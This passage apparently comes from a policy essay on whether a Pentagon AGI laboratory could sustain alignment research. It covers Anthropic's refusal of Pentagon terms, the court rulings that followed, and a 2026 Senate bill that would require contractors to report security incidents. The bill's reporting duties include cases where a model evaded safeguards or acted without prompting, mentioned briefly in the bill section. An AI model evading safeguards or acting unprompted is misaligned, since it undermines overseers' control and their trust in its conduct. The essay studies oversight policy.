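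Losing a private company's ability to refuse the Pentagon may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's refusal did not deny the Pentagon anything for long, since eight other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms nine weeks after the deadline. The refusal did produce a public argument and a court record that Congress and voters can use. Private companies may also refuse less often now. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Investors still bought its shares in November, so it could evidently withstand the pressure, but a smaller company might not survive a similar designation. An AGI program in the Pentagon should therefore be compared with companies that know what happened to Anthropic.

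The dispute is only indirect evidence about whether operational demands would crowd out alignment research, because it concerned what the military could do with a finished model. A company's limits on use don't determine whether it does good alignment research. The closest to direct evidence is Amodei's statement that Anthropic offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable and that the department did not accept. That is one side's account, and the department may have preferred to do such research elsewhere.

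The dispute is evidence of how the department's leaders respond when told that a system is not ready. Hegseth found Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to drop them. Alignment researchers in a Pentagon laboratory would sometimes have to give those leaders the same warning.

If Judge Lin is right that the department was punishing public criticism, a researcher who objected privately might fare better than Amodei did. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself was the problem, keeping quiet would not help a researcher who declined to approve a system, and the power to delay would have to belong to someone the secretary could not easily remove.

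### A Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed requiring AI companies to tell the Pentagon much more about their models. Their 18-page Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

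The companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model had evaded safeguards, acted without prompting, or otherwise behaved in a concerning way. This is some of the information alignment researchers most want.

Companies would have fairly tight deadlines, with 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying behavior by a model. The seven days would begin only when the company found the problem material, so it could still delay reporting. Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. If a company released a model just after certifying and the department deployed it within Hegseth's 30 days, staff could use it for two months before the next certification.

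Banks presented the bill as protection against spies and insiders, while Gillibrand warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the Pentagon deployed powerful AI without guardrails. Having both arguments may help the bill pass, because a senator who cares little about alignment can support it to keep secrets from China. But the sponsors have little time, since any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

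The bill would give the Pentagon information but not the specialists to interpret it. The reporting duties would also fall on contractors, so a laboratory that the department ran itself would not have to report anything. To cover such a laboratory, Congress would need to write similar duties for it and name someone outside the department to receive the reports.
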